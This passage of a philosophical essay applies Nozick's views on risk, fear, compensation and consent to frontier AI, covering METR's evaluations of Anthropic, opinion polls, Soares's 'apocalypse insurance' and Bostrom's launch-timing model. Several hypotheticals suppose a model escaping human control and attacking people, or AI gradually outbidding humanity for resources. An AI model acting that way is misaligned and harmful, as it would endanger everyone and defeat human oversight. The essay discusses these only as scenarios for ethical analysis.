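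The principle also applies outside punishment, however. A contractor who is about to blow up a warehouse must check that nobody is inside, even though warehouses awaiting demolition are nearly always empty. If he can't get onto one of the floors, he has to wait. Unlike the cook, he has a specific reason to think his act might kill someone and a way to find out.

Frontier developers are more like the contractor. They can't plausibly claim that they never considered the possibility of disaster, since Anthropic's August report on the subject is 186 pages long. They also chose to build something new, so they can't rely on long experience as a cook can.

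But the contractor can eventually open the door, while a developer may run every feasible test and remain unsure. Nozick's wording seems to forbid the act in that case, because a developer in the best position to find out may still not have found out. Just as a judge who still has serious doubts after examining all the evidence should not convict, the developer would have to wait for better tests, perhaps for years.

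The developer's best response is to argue about C. It might say that it only has to show that the risk is acceptably low, not that no disaster will happen. This is reasonable, because nobody could show that a car will never cause an accident either. METR's best guess would then count in Anthropic's favour. But somebody would have to say how low is low enough, and Nozick found no workable cutoff for expected harm.

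A developer might also point to Nozick's comparison with other methods in use, and argue that its own precautions are no worse than its competitors'. This argument works better for courts than for AI. People need some way of dealing with criminals, so it makes sense to compare the available methods, but a developer can usually choose not to do a training run. If every developer is equally unsure whether its model is safe, that is no reason to let them all continue.

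The principle therefore still applies to production, but in a narrower form. People who have good reason to think their project might kill strangers must, before going ahead, investigate the risk as well as they feasibly can and find adequate grounds for thinking it acceptable. The duty to investigate is easier to defend than any particular standard for what counts as adequate.

If Nozick's procedural right extends to AI, developers would also have a duty to show other people the results. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything, because some information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This could in principle satisfy Nozick, who allows people to have an agency exercise their right of resistance for them. But the people at risk did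 not appoint METR, and they still see only part of its evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators' competence. Nozick asks for something similar on page 102. A developer may have good reasons for secrecy, but on Nozick's view the people at risk don't have to accept any of its claims on trust.

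### Would this permit almost any coercion?

Warren objects that allowing force against unknown risks would permit almost any coercion. For example, nobody has ruled out the possibility that a neighbour is building a bomb in his cellar, or that a new religious movement will turn violent. If ignorance were enough to justify force, suspicious people would also have little reason to learn more.

The best reply is that the epistemic principle also applies to the people who want to use force. Anyone who breaks into a neighbour's cellar knows that this violates the neighbour's rights unless something justifies it, so he has to establish the justification first. His own ignorance about the cellar doesn't provide one. Likewise, a government may not stop a training run just because its officials have never looked into the project. They need good evidence that the developer is about to endanger people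 without adequate grounds for thinking the risk acceptable. Evidence that the developer lacks such grounds is often easier to obtain than knowledge of how large the risk is.

A developer that hides its evidence weakens this defence. If Nozick's procedural right extends to AI, people may resist while they wait for information that the developer owes them. The developer can end that kind of resistance by disclosing enough, whereas the man with the cellar cannot satisfy neighbours who are determined to suspect him.

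Nozick also requires an agency to pay for mistaken interference. An agency may delay a punishment while it investigates whether the method used to decide guilt is reliable. If the method's reliability was unknown and it proves reliable, the agency must pay full compensation for the delay (p. 104). If it proves unreliable, the agency owes compensation only for any disadvantage. Suppose a government delays a model for three months of tests, which costs the developer $50 million. By the same rule, the government would owe the full $50 million if the model turned out to be safe. If the model turned out to be unsafe, the government would perhaps owe a rich company nothing.

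This reply works well for the cellar, where a search would settle the matter, but less well for AI, because three months of tests might settle nothing. Nozick asks who bears the burden of proof about a method's reliability (p. 104) but does not answer. If the government has to prove danger, it may never be able to stop a project that could kill millions of people. If the developer has to prove safety, the government can wait indefinitely at the developer's expense. Warren's worry is strongest in the second case, and Nozick's principle does not remove it.

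### When the government and the developer disagree

Somebody also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Libertarians were already arguing about who may settle such questions before Nozick's book appeared. In 1969, as Warren recounts, the young anarchist Roy Childs put a dilemma to the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended a minimal state. He argued that a state that shuts down a rival protective service is the first to use force, but if it lets the rival operate, it is only one firm among others and not a state.

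Nozick tries to escape the dilemma on pages 108 to 110. In his account, everyone has the right to resist methods that are unreliable, or that nobody has shown to be reliable, and the dominant agency claims no special right to judge them. But the agency is stronger than everyone else, so only it can act on its own judgment without fear of punishment. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly because it comes from power. He expects the agency to have a strong tendency to approve its own methods and reject other people's, even when the methods are the same.

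If a government considers a training run too dangerous and the developer considers it safe, neither is right merely because of its position. A government that stops a safe project wrongs the developer, however sincere its officials are. Its decision will prevail anyway, and the developer has no higher authority to appeal to. Nozick's theory explains why the decision prevails but gives the developer no reason to believe it is correct. His remark about self-approval is also a reason to be wary of a government that forbids private training runs while conducting similar ones itself.

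Both sides could agree in advance to accept a neutral evaluator, but Nozick doubts such remedies because people who disagree about a danger may also disagree about which procedure should settle it (p. 98). Some people would rather fight than lose, and these might include officials who expect a million deaths or a developer who expects to cure cancer. Nozick refuses to say that they must always accept the procedure's result, since one of them may be right that losing would be worse than the conflict.

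Even an evaluator whom both sides trust may not end the dispute. In the October review, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it also found that the evidence was far from adequate. The developer and the government could each accurately quote the part that supported their side.

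## Does public fear of AI justify a ban?

Many people are already afraid of frontier AI, though evaluators and governments may argue for years about how dangerous it is. Nozick thinks fear can be a reason to forbid an act even if the person who does it will pay for all the damage. If this applies to AI, a government might be able to forbid a project because it frightens people, without first settling how dangerous it is.

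### Nozick's argument from fear

On page 66, Nozick imagines a man, X, who hears that someone slipped in front of a house, broke his arm and collected $2,000 in compensation. X thinks the money fully makes up for the injury. Then somebody tells X that he may break X's arm in the next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does. X still walks around nervously, jumping at noises behind him.

Nozick contrasts this with a warning that someone may take his car during the next month and will fully compensate him for the loss and inconvenience. Nozick wouldn't spend that month in fear. Both acts cross a boundary and are fully compensated, but people dread only the first.

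His argument, on pages 65 to 71, has six steps:

1. People fear some boundary crossings, such as assault, even when they know they would receive full compensation.
2. If a society allows these acts as long as the attacker pays, everyone knows that he might be the next victim.
3. Attackers compensate only the people they attack. Other people are afraid too, but no particular attacker caused their fear, so it is unclear who should compensate them for it.
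4. Allowing the acts therefore imposes a cost on many people that nobody makes good.
5. Punishing attackers, as well as making them pay, reduces the fear by making attacks less common.
6. The public therefore has a legitimate interest in forbidding these acts.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people lets anyone break another person's arm if they pay $2,000, and attackers break ten people's arms a year. The attackers pay $20,000 in total. If each of the other 9,990 residents would pay $50 a year to be rid of the worry, their fear amounts to a loss of $499,500 a year, and nobody compensates them for it.

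Nozick uses this to distinguish private wrongs from wrongs with a public component (p. 67). Taking the car is a private wrong, because only its owner needs compensation. Assault has a public component, because it frightens people who have not been assaulted.

Nozick considers whether attackers could prevent the fear by paying victims immediately and bribing them to keep quiet. He replies that people would still know they lived under a system that allowed this, and couldn't estimate their own danger if nobody reported the attacks. The same would be true if AI companies settled with victims in secret, since people who suspected this couldn't tell whether accidents were rare.

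Nozick also asks whether the argument is too utilitarian, since it justifies punishing an attacker partly because of fear he didn't cause (p. 69). He answers that we have to consider the consequences of leaving an act legal as well as those of the act itself. A follower of Nozick could add that the attacker had no right to break anyone's arm, so fear only helps to decide whether he should be punished as well as made to pay compensation. This reply is harder to apply to an AI developer that has not yet crossed anyone's boundary.

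### Limits of the argument

Fear can justify a ban only if the feared act itself crosses a boundary. A village that fears a new supermarket therefore has no right to keep it out.

People may also feel no fear when the probability of harm is low. In a footnote on page 72, Nozick notes that people may not fear a risky act even though they would dread its result if they knew it was coming. If people believed the imaginary training run gave each of them a one in eight million chance of dying, most would probably worry about it no more than they do about passing cars. Many such risks together might frighten them, but it would then be hard to say which ones to forbid.

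The argument also assumes that having to pay compensation wouldn't deter enough attacks to put people at ease. Nozick says on page 69 that the argument fails if this assumption is wrong.

Nozick wonders whether people who grew up among frequent, random attacks would get used to them (p. 70). If they would, he admits, fear isn't a very deep explanation of why we forbid such acts. This seems right, because random beatings would still be wrong even if people had learned to tolerate them. Fear is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for forbidding assault, although it may be a good additional one.

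### What polls show about fear of AI

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since (Pew Research Center, 2026).

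The wording of a survey question affects the answers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In all five, however, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively.

Other pollsters have asked about specific dangers. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), commissioned by the American campaign group Demand Progress, asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Of these, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question is leading because it supplies frightening examples. It also covers only what could happen, and someone can agree that a car could be used dangerously without being afraid of cars.

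A year later, a poll for Politico asked 2,064 adults about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

People who give such answers may not feel much fear. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI. Some of them may be frightened but believe that politicians can't help. Still, most people who expected an attacker to break their arm next month would probably consider it urgent.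 Nozick recognized that fear would be hard to measure, and asked how anyone could determine "how jumpy people generally are" (p. 70).

These questions also don't test the first step of Nozick's argument, which is about people who know they would be fully compensated. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Part of the public's fear may be that nobody would compensate them for damage caused by AI, and a reliable guarantee of compensation could remove that part.

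Young adults offer some evidence on whether people will get used to AI. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Familiarity has not calmed them so far. But chatbots have been common for only about four years, so even the youngest adults in the survey didn't have them in early childhood.

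### Which fears count?

Nozick's argument requires people to fear a kind of act, such as assault, because otherwise nobody could say what to forbid. They don't need to know who might commit it. Pew's question about the growing use of AI concerns a general condition, as does the finding in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Someone who finds the pace of change unsettling has not identified an act that would violate his rights.

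The table sorts some common fears by two questions that Nozick's argument raises. Only the first three can support a ban on his grounds.

| What people fear | Does it cross a boundary? | Would they fear it even with full compensation guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Death in an epidemic that someone designed with AI | Yes | Yes, since no payment can compensate the dead |
| Injury by an AI-controlled weapon | Yes | Probably |
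| Theft and publication of their private messages | Yes | Probably, because of the humiliation |
| Theft of money that their bank will refund | Yes | Probably not |
| Losing a job to a cheaper AI model | No | Irrelevant |
| Living in a world full of AI | No | Irrelevant |

A scam that empties a bank account resembles the taking of the car if the victim can count on a quick refund. But people may fear a fraud that exposes their secrets even if they expect compensation, since Nozick notes on page 70 that people may fear shame and disgrace even when they know they will be compensated.

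Job loss is one of the most widespread fears about AI. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. But a translator who loses her clients to an AI model is in the same position as the old baker who lost his customers to a better shop. Her loss may be severe, and other moral theories might give the government a reason to prevent it, but on Nozick's theory it violates nobody's rights.

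Even when a fear counts, it may not be a fear of the act that a government wants to forbid. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so autonomously. Someone who worries that a terrorist will use AI to make a virus fears the terrorist's attack. The argument from fear supports forbidding that attack, which is already a crime, but it doesn't directly support forbidding a company to train the model.

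A defender of a ban could extend the argument to training by saying that imposing a feared risk is itself a boundary crossing, a possibility Nozick mentions on page 76. Taken alone, this claim would remove the supermarket's protection, because enough fear could turn almost any act into a boundary crossing. A more defensible version would count people's fear only if the thing they fear would cross a boundary and the forbidden act would make it more likely. Fear of an epidemic could then count against a training run, but someone would have to show that the run increased the danger.

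### Are developers' warnings like a threat?

On page 68, Nozick considers a man who announces that he will commit a feared act whenever he likes. The man promises to compensate his victims and everyone the announcement frightens, so no fear seems to go uncompensated. Nozick replies that almost nobody could afford this, and that people might worry about other announcements they hadn't heard. He concedes that this worry may be too slight to justify a ban. He also thinks the man might owe market compensation, which would be especially hard to calculate when the harm is fear.

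As in Nozick's example, people are learning about a danger through alarming announcements from those who help to create it. The Express Tribune reported in September that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI. About half of the Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

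The cost of compensating people for their fear might not stop a large AI company. In a Quinnipiac poll, about 38% of American adults said they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which corresponds to roughly 100 million people. If each of them accepted $100 as compensation, the total would be $10 billion, which a few companies could afford. But $100 is an arbitrary price, and someone who expects AI to kill his children might refuse any offer. It would also be hard to decide which company owed the money, since many people are afraid of AI in general.

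A more important difference is that Nozick's announcer intends to do the thing people fear, while a developer may issue a warning because it hopes to prevent a disaster. Such a developer is more like a chemical company that tells its neighbours a tank might leak. If the company had to pay for the fear its warning caused, it would have a reason to say nothing, and the neighbours would be less able to protect themselves.

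The fear caused by an honest warning therefore shouldn't count against the developer that gave it. The warning can still be evidence that the developer knew its work needed a justification, which matters under Nozick's epistemic principle. A company that exaggerates the danger to make its products seem powerful has little reason to complain when frightened people demand restrictions.

### Rothbard's objection

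In Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, another chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard argues that once people may use force because they fear someone's risky activities, "any tyranny becomes justified". He asks why the state shouldn't lock up all the teenagers in a group with a high crime rate until they are old enough to be less dangerous, and compensate them with healthy food, playgrounds and training in a trade. He also returns to the ban on alcohol, and suggests that the state could compensate drinkers with free grape juice.

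Nozick's best reply is that his argument from fear is about forbidding acts. Fear of robbery is a reason to forbid robbery, but a teenager walking down the street isn't robbing anyone. To detain him, the state would need a separate argument for restraining people who might commit crimes later. The alcohol example is closer, but the state can forbid drunk driving, which endangers others directly, and still let people drink at home.

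Whether a training run is more like drunk driving or brewing beer depends on which danger people fear. A brewer's beer hurts strangers only if a drinker does something reckless. If people fear that criminals will misuse a model, the developer is like the brewer. If they fear that the model will escape human control and attack people, the developer is more like the drunk driver, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone else misusing the model.

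Another reply on Nozick's behalf is that even Rothbard allows force against a man who points a gun but hasn't fired, so the two disagree only about how much risk justifies force. Warren considers this reply but rejects it on the grounds that beginning an attack differs from merely making one more likely. That distinction still leaves drunk driving unexplained.

Rothbard also objects that fear and risk are subjective, and that people can measure risk only in cases such as lotteries and roulette, where the same random event happens many times. This goes too far about risk, since insurers price car accidents without needing every trip to be identical. His objection is stronger for fear, because two people who face the same danger may feel very different amounts of fear, and Nozick himself says that fear looks different in hindsight (p. 68).

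People can also fear the state. Rothbard imagines an anarchist so horrified by the creation of a state that no payment could console him, and argues that one such person would be enough to defeat Nozick's account of how a state could legitimately arise. He also thinks the danger of tyranny is far greater than the danger from a few unreliable protective agencies. Similarly, some people may fear a government with the power to stop any AI project more than they fear the projects. Under Nozick's theory, their fear counts if they expect the government to violate their rights, as many governments have done. Nozick offers no method for weighing one group's fear against another's, so the argument from fear can't settle the disagreement between them.

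### Mistaken and stirred-up fear

Nozick bases his argument on the fear that people actually feel. In a note on page 339, he says that some fears may be too irrational for public policy to respect, but adds that this would be hard to say about fear of bodily harm. Yet people can fear bodily harm from something harmless. Suppose a rumour wrongly convinces a town that a new radio mast causes cancer. If fear were enough to justify a ban, the town could ban the mast and then lift the ban after an advertising campaign calmed people, although the danger had not changed.

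In a footnote on page 76, Nozick asks whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquilizers instead of paying compensation. Tranquilizers might calm people who live next to a leaking gas tank, but they wouldn't fix the leak. Similarly, an AI company that reassured the public without making its models safer would reduce fear but not the risk.

People's fear of AI seems to depend partly on whom they trust. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. All three groups live with the same AI models, so differences in actual danger are unlikely to explain most of this gap. If the law depended on public fear, campaigners would have a reason to increase it and companies a reason to reduce it.

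Nozick could reply that fear should count only when people have good grounds for it. This would protect the owner of the radio mast and make scare campaigns less rewarding. But a government would then have to assess the danger after all, and would face the same disagreements that divided Anthropic and METR. If the government found good evidence that a project might kill or injure people, their fear would be a further reason to forbid the project rather than let the developer proceed and pay for any damage later.

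## What if the harm could never be compensated?

A developer can offer compensation only for damage that payment can repair, and no payment can repair a death. Nozick raises this problem on pages 65 and 66, where he calls it "difficult", and gives a partial answer on page 77. That answer works for ordinary accidents but not for human extinction.

### Harms that no payment can repair

Suppose a society's only rule is that people may cross one another's boundaries if they fully compensate their victims. Full compensation means leaving the victim no worse off, which a murderer can never do. The rule therefore in effect forbids murder, even without an explicit ban.

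The rule is less helpful for acts that only might kill. If a training run hurts nobody, the developer owes nothing and has broken no rule. If the run kills people, the developer can't compensate them and should never have started. Officials who must decide beforehand don't know which will happen. They could forbid every act that has any chance of killing someone, but they would then have to ban all traffic.

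Nozick mentions payments to the victim's relatives or favourite charity, or for an elaborate grave, but notes that these do little for the victim. He proposes letting people sell the right to the payment while they are alive, as the factory's neighbours could. If a quarry had to pay $10 million to the estate of anyone its blasting killed, a villager with a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed by it each year might sell his claim for $900 a year and spend the money himself.

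Nozick says only that each person might find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory beforehand. This is a lower standard than full compensation, because the arrangement compensates people for facing a risk of death but not for dying.

### Why extinction defeats the sale

The imaginary training run that killed a billion people defeated this scheme because the developer would have owed more than all the world's wealth. Extinction defeats it even if the developer is infinitely rich:

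1. The law requires a developer to pay $10 million to the estate of anyone its model kills.
2. A woman offers to sell her claim to a company.
3. The company can collect only if the model kills her.
4. If the model kills everyone, nobody is left to make the payment, enforce it or receive it.
5. The company will therefore pay nothing for the part of her claim that covers extinction, whether the chance is one in a billion or one in two.
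6. She receives no money in advance, and her estate receives none afterwards.

A developer that cared only about its legal bills would have more reason to prevent a disaster that killed 10,000 people than one that killed everyone. Ordinary insurance may help with disasters that leave survivors, but any payment for extinction has to be made beforehand.

### Apocalypse insurance

In 2023, Nate Soares, later co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed that AI companies pay for this risk in advance. He argued that taking large risks with other people's lives while keeping the profits is an indirect form of theft, so even a strict libertarian could demand that a company pay everyone it endangers or stop. He called the payment "apocalypse insurance", although unlike normal insurance, the money goes to the people at risk before anything happens. In Nozick's terms, the companies would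 be paying everyone in the world for their exposure to the risk.

The table shows what a developer would owe for different chances of extinction if each life is worth $10 million and 8.2 billion people are at risk.

| Chance of extinction | Payment to each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $0.01 | $82 million |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $82 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion |
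| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $820 trillion |

A very large company might be able to pay for a one-in-a-million risk, but nobody could pay for a 1% risk. That would cost $820 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

Even these totals are probably too low for the larger risks. Economists derive figures such as $10 million from small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one of them annually, they accept $10 million in total for one death, but none of them has agreed to die for that amount.

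As the risk grows, money becomes a worse substitute for safety, because people can enjoy it only if they survive. Suppose a woman values death at 0 and her present life at 1, and no amount of money could raise the value of her life above 1.25. She will accept a chance p of dying only if

(1 − p) × 1.25 ≥ 1

so p can be at most 20%. Above that, no payment is enough. For a rich man whose life money could improve by only 5%, the limit is about 4.8%. One of Soares's critics pointed out that, because a developer must pay everyone, a single rich person who refuses every price could make the project unaffordable.

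The workers' wages also reflect a risk only to themselves. A worker who dies can leave money to her children, but extinction would kill the children too. She might reasonably refuse $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction even if she would accept it for the same chance of dying in an accident.

Other critics asked how anyone would know what risk to charge for. Soares suggested prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events. A simple bet on extinction fails, like the sale of death payments, because the winner can't collect. People could instead take money now and repay more later if the world survives. Ignoring interest, someone who takes $100 and promises to repay $150 breaks even if the chance of extinction is one in three. Such bets might help set a price, but they don't compensate anyone, because the borrower has promised to repay the money if he lives.

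Very small risks cause a different problem. At $10 million a life, everyone alive is worth $82 quadrillion, so a one-in-82-billion chance of killing them all costs $1 million. No physicist or biologist could measure the danger of an experiment that precisely. Soares accepts that some risks are too small to be worth charging for, but then somebody has to choose a cutoff, and Nozick couldn't find a principled way to choose one.

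Some libertarian readers worried that officials could use the same reasoning to charge for imaginary harms. For example, a preacher who believes that blasphemy causes earthquakes could demand payment from blasphemers. The answer was that people should pay only for real dangers, and courts would have to decide which ones are real. This rules out the preacher's claim, but courts would find AI much harder to judge because informed people disagree about how dangerous it is.

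Soares's apocalypse insurance would also miss some ways in which people could lose everything. AI systems might gradually outbid people for land and energy until humanity had nothing left, without stealing anything or crossing any of Nozick's boundaries. Nozick's theory and Soares's scheme both deal with this less easily than with a sudden attack.

Soares presented the idea as a principle, not a full policy. He would prefer people to refuse to trade with companies that don't pay, but he doubts the world can organize this, so he supports a government-enforced shutdown of advanced AI development. The idea is more useful as a test. A company that says its risk is worth taking should be able to explain why the people bearing it would accept what they get in return.

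### Could AI's benefits be the compensation?

A developer might reply that it will compensate people with cures and longer lives. Soares allows companies to pay part of the compensation from the value their technology creates. But a critic noted that a company planning to keep 10% of an immense future fortune could offer to keep 9% and call the difference compensation. The company would have paid nothing yet, and the danger would be the same.

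The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a more serious case that the gamble could benefit the people who face it. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves greatly.

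His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

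The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, after more safety work. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The formula in Bostrom's appendix implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Waiting makes sense only while a year of safety work improves people's chances by more than a year of ordinary deaths reduces them.

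| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, dislike gambling with their lives and expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good. If the risk starts at 20% or more and falls by 10% a year, launching at the best time in these versions still carries roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. In other versions, safety work goes fastest once the system exists, so developers should build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. He says the analysis supports no particular policy by itself, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

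These numbers can't show that each person would receive compensation, because people have different amounts to lose. Suppose an old woman expects to live 5 more years and a child 70, each with a constant yearly chance of dying. The risk of launching is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, reaching about 11% in 14 years. Putting them into Bostrom's model gives these life expectancies:

| | Never launch | Launch now | Launch in 14 years |
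|---|---|---|---|
| Old woman | 5 years | 700 years | About 80 years |
| Child | 70 years | 700 years | About 1,030 years |

The old woman and the child both gain from an immediate launch if the alternative is no launch at all. But if refusing to launch today would lead to a safer launch in 14 years, launching today leaves the child about 330 expected years worse off and so doesn't fully compensate the child. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. No single date suits everyone, and the developer can't choose separate dates for the old woman and the child.

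A footnote in the paper raises a more basic difficulty by allowing the chance of doom to mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Nozick treats people as separate, so the higher average couldn't justify this launch to the people it killed. Bostrom's simple model is only a first step, and he later considers how gains and losses fall on different people.

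### Can a good gamble replace consent?

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences. People may want their children to be happy, or want to live in a world they understand, but a calculation of life expectancy doesn't include these wishes. The comparison also seems to let a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can help whoever has to decide.

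Anyone who gives this reply concedes the point that matters most to Nozick, that an act can cross a person's boundary even if it is likely to benefit them. For example, a surgeon who forces an unwilling man into surgery crosses the man's boundary even if the operation is likely to save his life.

Nozick does allow some crossings without prior consent, and a developer could say that negotiating with 8.2 billion people is impossible. But his exception doesn't easily cover a serious risk of extinction:

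- Something other than the victim's refusal must prevent an agreement (p. 71). Many people can answer, and some have already said no.
- The act must not spread the kind of fear that justifies a ban (p. 72). People fear being killed even if someone promises to pay.
- The person who crosses the boundary must compensate the victims afterwards, which is impossible if everyone is dead.

Ambulances show why expected benefits still matter. A speeding ambulance slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, but most of them are safer in a town with ambulances than in one without. It would be absurd to ask each pedestrian for permission. A similar argument would be quite persuasive if the imaginary training run had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing cancer, but much less persuasive if the chance of killing everyone were one in five. No town would accept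 an ambulance service that had a 20% chance of killing all its residents, even if they could otherwise expect to live much longer.

The developer also can't assume that every benefit counts as compensation. If a baker drives into a customer's fence, he can't deduct her enjoyment of his bread from the repair bill, because she already pays for the bread. Similarly, a company that sells a cure for cancer has made a trade with its patients, and it would need some further reason to count their gain as compensation for endangering them.

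Stricter libertarians would reject even a generous payment. Warren quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who argued in 1977 that a price agreed beforehand makes an exchange permissible, while compensation "does not make an aggression permissible". Nozick would reply that some compensated boundary crossings are not violations. But his reasons concern crossings for which people can be compensated, and he has no similar argument for killing people.

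### Do rights give way to prevent a catastrophe?

In a footnote on page 30, Nozick leaves open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror" and, if so, what structure his theory would have.

Warren describes two versions of natural rights that answer this question differently. If rights are absolute, only a person's consent can make it permissible to cross his boundary. If they are bounded, people may also cross it when consent is impossible, when a catastrophe is imminent, or to avoid another crossing. Under the bounded version, a man running from an axe murderer could cut across a stranger's lawn. Because of his views on risk and compensation, Nozick permits more crossings than either version, but he doesn't say which version is right about catastrophes.

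Professor Evil's reality-destroying machine seems to make an exception unavoidable. Yet Warren would let people kill a mad scientist to save the world, but not torture an innocent child to stop Martian blackmailers from destroying the world. Self-defense can explain why people may stop the scientist, but the child has threatened nobody. The two cases suggest that the catastrophe clause matters mainly when saving the world requires wronging an innocent person.

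Suppose a model is about to escape human control and kill everyone, and the only way to stop it is to cut power to a whole district. Shutting down the developer's computers might count as self-defense, but shutting off a neighbour's ventilator would not, because she has endangered nobody. If rights are absolute, officials must leave the power on, even though she will then die along with everyone else. That conclusion is very hard to accept, which is a good reason to think that rights can sometimes be overridden.

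Most decisions about AI will be less clear. If the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would still be 8.2 million, but the neighbour would almost certainly have survived if officials had done nothing. Someone who accepts the exception has to say how likely and how close the catastrophe must be. Nozick's footnote gives no guidance on either, so it can't by itself justify stopping a project whose danger is remote or poorly understood.

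Developers could also try to use the exception. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and a developer might call this a catastrophe that justifies endangering others. Deaths from disease might count even though disease violates nobody's rights, because Nozick doesn't say that a moral horror must involve a violation. But an exception meant to prevent catastrophe gives little support to an act that might cause a much larger one, especially if more safety work could reduce the danger first.

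### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. Nozick's theory has no obvious way to count this as a wrong against them, because someone who never exists has no boundary that others could cross and no earlier position that compensation could restore.

If a company buries a drum of poison that leaks in 80 years, the leak will cross the boundaries of people who are not alive today. They can't consent now, but the company can put money in a trust for them. A trust couldn't compensate anyone for extinction, because it would have no beneficiaries.

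Warren points out that children can't consent to being born, yet it would be strange to say that having children violates their rights. So the lack of consent from someone who doesn't exist can't be enough to forbid an act. But this doesn't make the loss of future generations unimportant.

Soares thought premiums should ideally reflect everything humanity might achieve. Including just 100 billion future people would raise the price of a one-in-a-million risk from $82 billion to about $1.08 trillion. Most of the money would be owed to people who don't exist yet, and he admitted he didn't know how to charge a company on their behalf.

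In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for separate work. This choice greatly affects the answer. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. A critic discussing the paper said that if only the living count, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on small chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view and didn't endorse that part as the whole truth.

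Nozick's system can still take future people into account indirectly, through what living people want for them. A man who wants his family to continue after him may demand more compensation for a risk of extinction than for an equal risk to himself alone. Readers of Bostrom's paper disagreed about how common such wishes are. One cited a survey in which Schubert and colleagues found that people, when asked plainly, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments already plan for the distant future when they store nuclear waste.

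A follower of Nozick could think it terrible for humanity to end even if nobody alive cared about later generations. Nozick says that political philosophy is concerned only with certain ways people may not use one another (p. 32), so rights are not the whole of morality. But people who would never be born have given his state no rights to enforce, so it would have to stop a dangerous AI project on behalf of the people the project might kill.

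## Have people consented to the risks of AI?

In Nozick's theory, people an AI project might kill would have no complaint if they had agreed to the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks nobody has asked them. In a February 2026 interview with AFP, published by Courthouse News as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he accused governments of letting companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He made the same comparison on a podcast, adding that the companies were doing it "without our permission", according to StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*.

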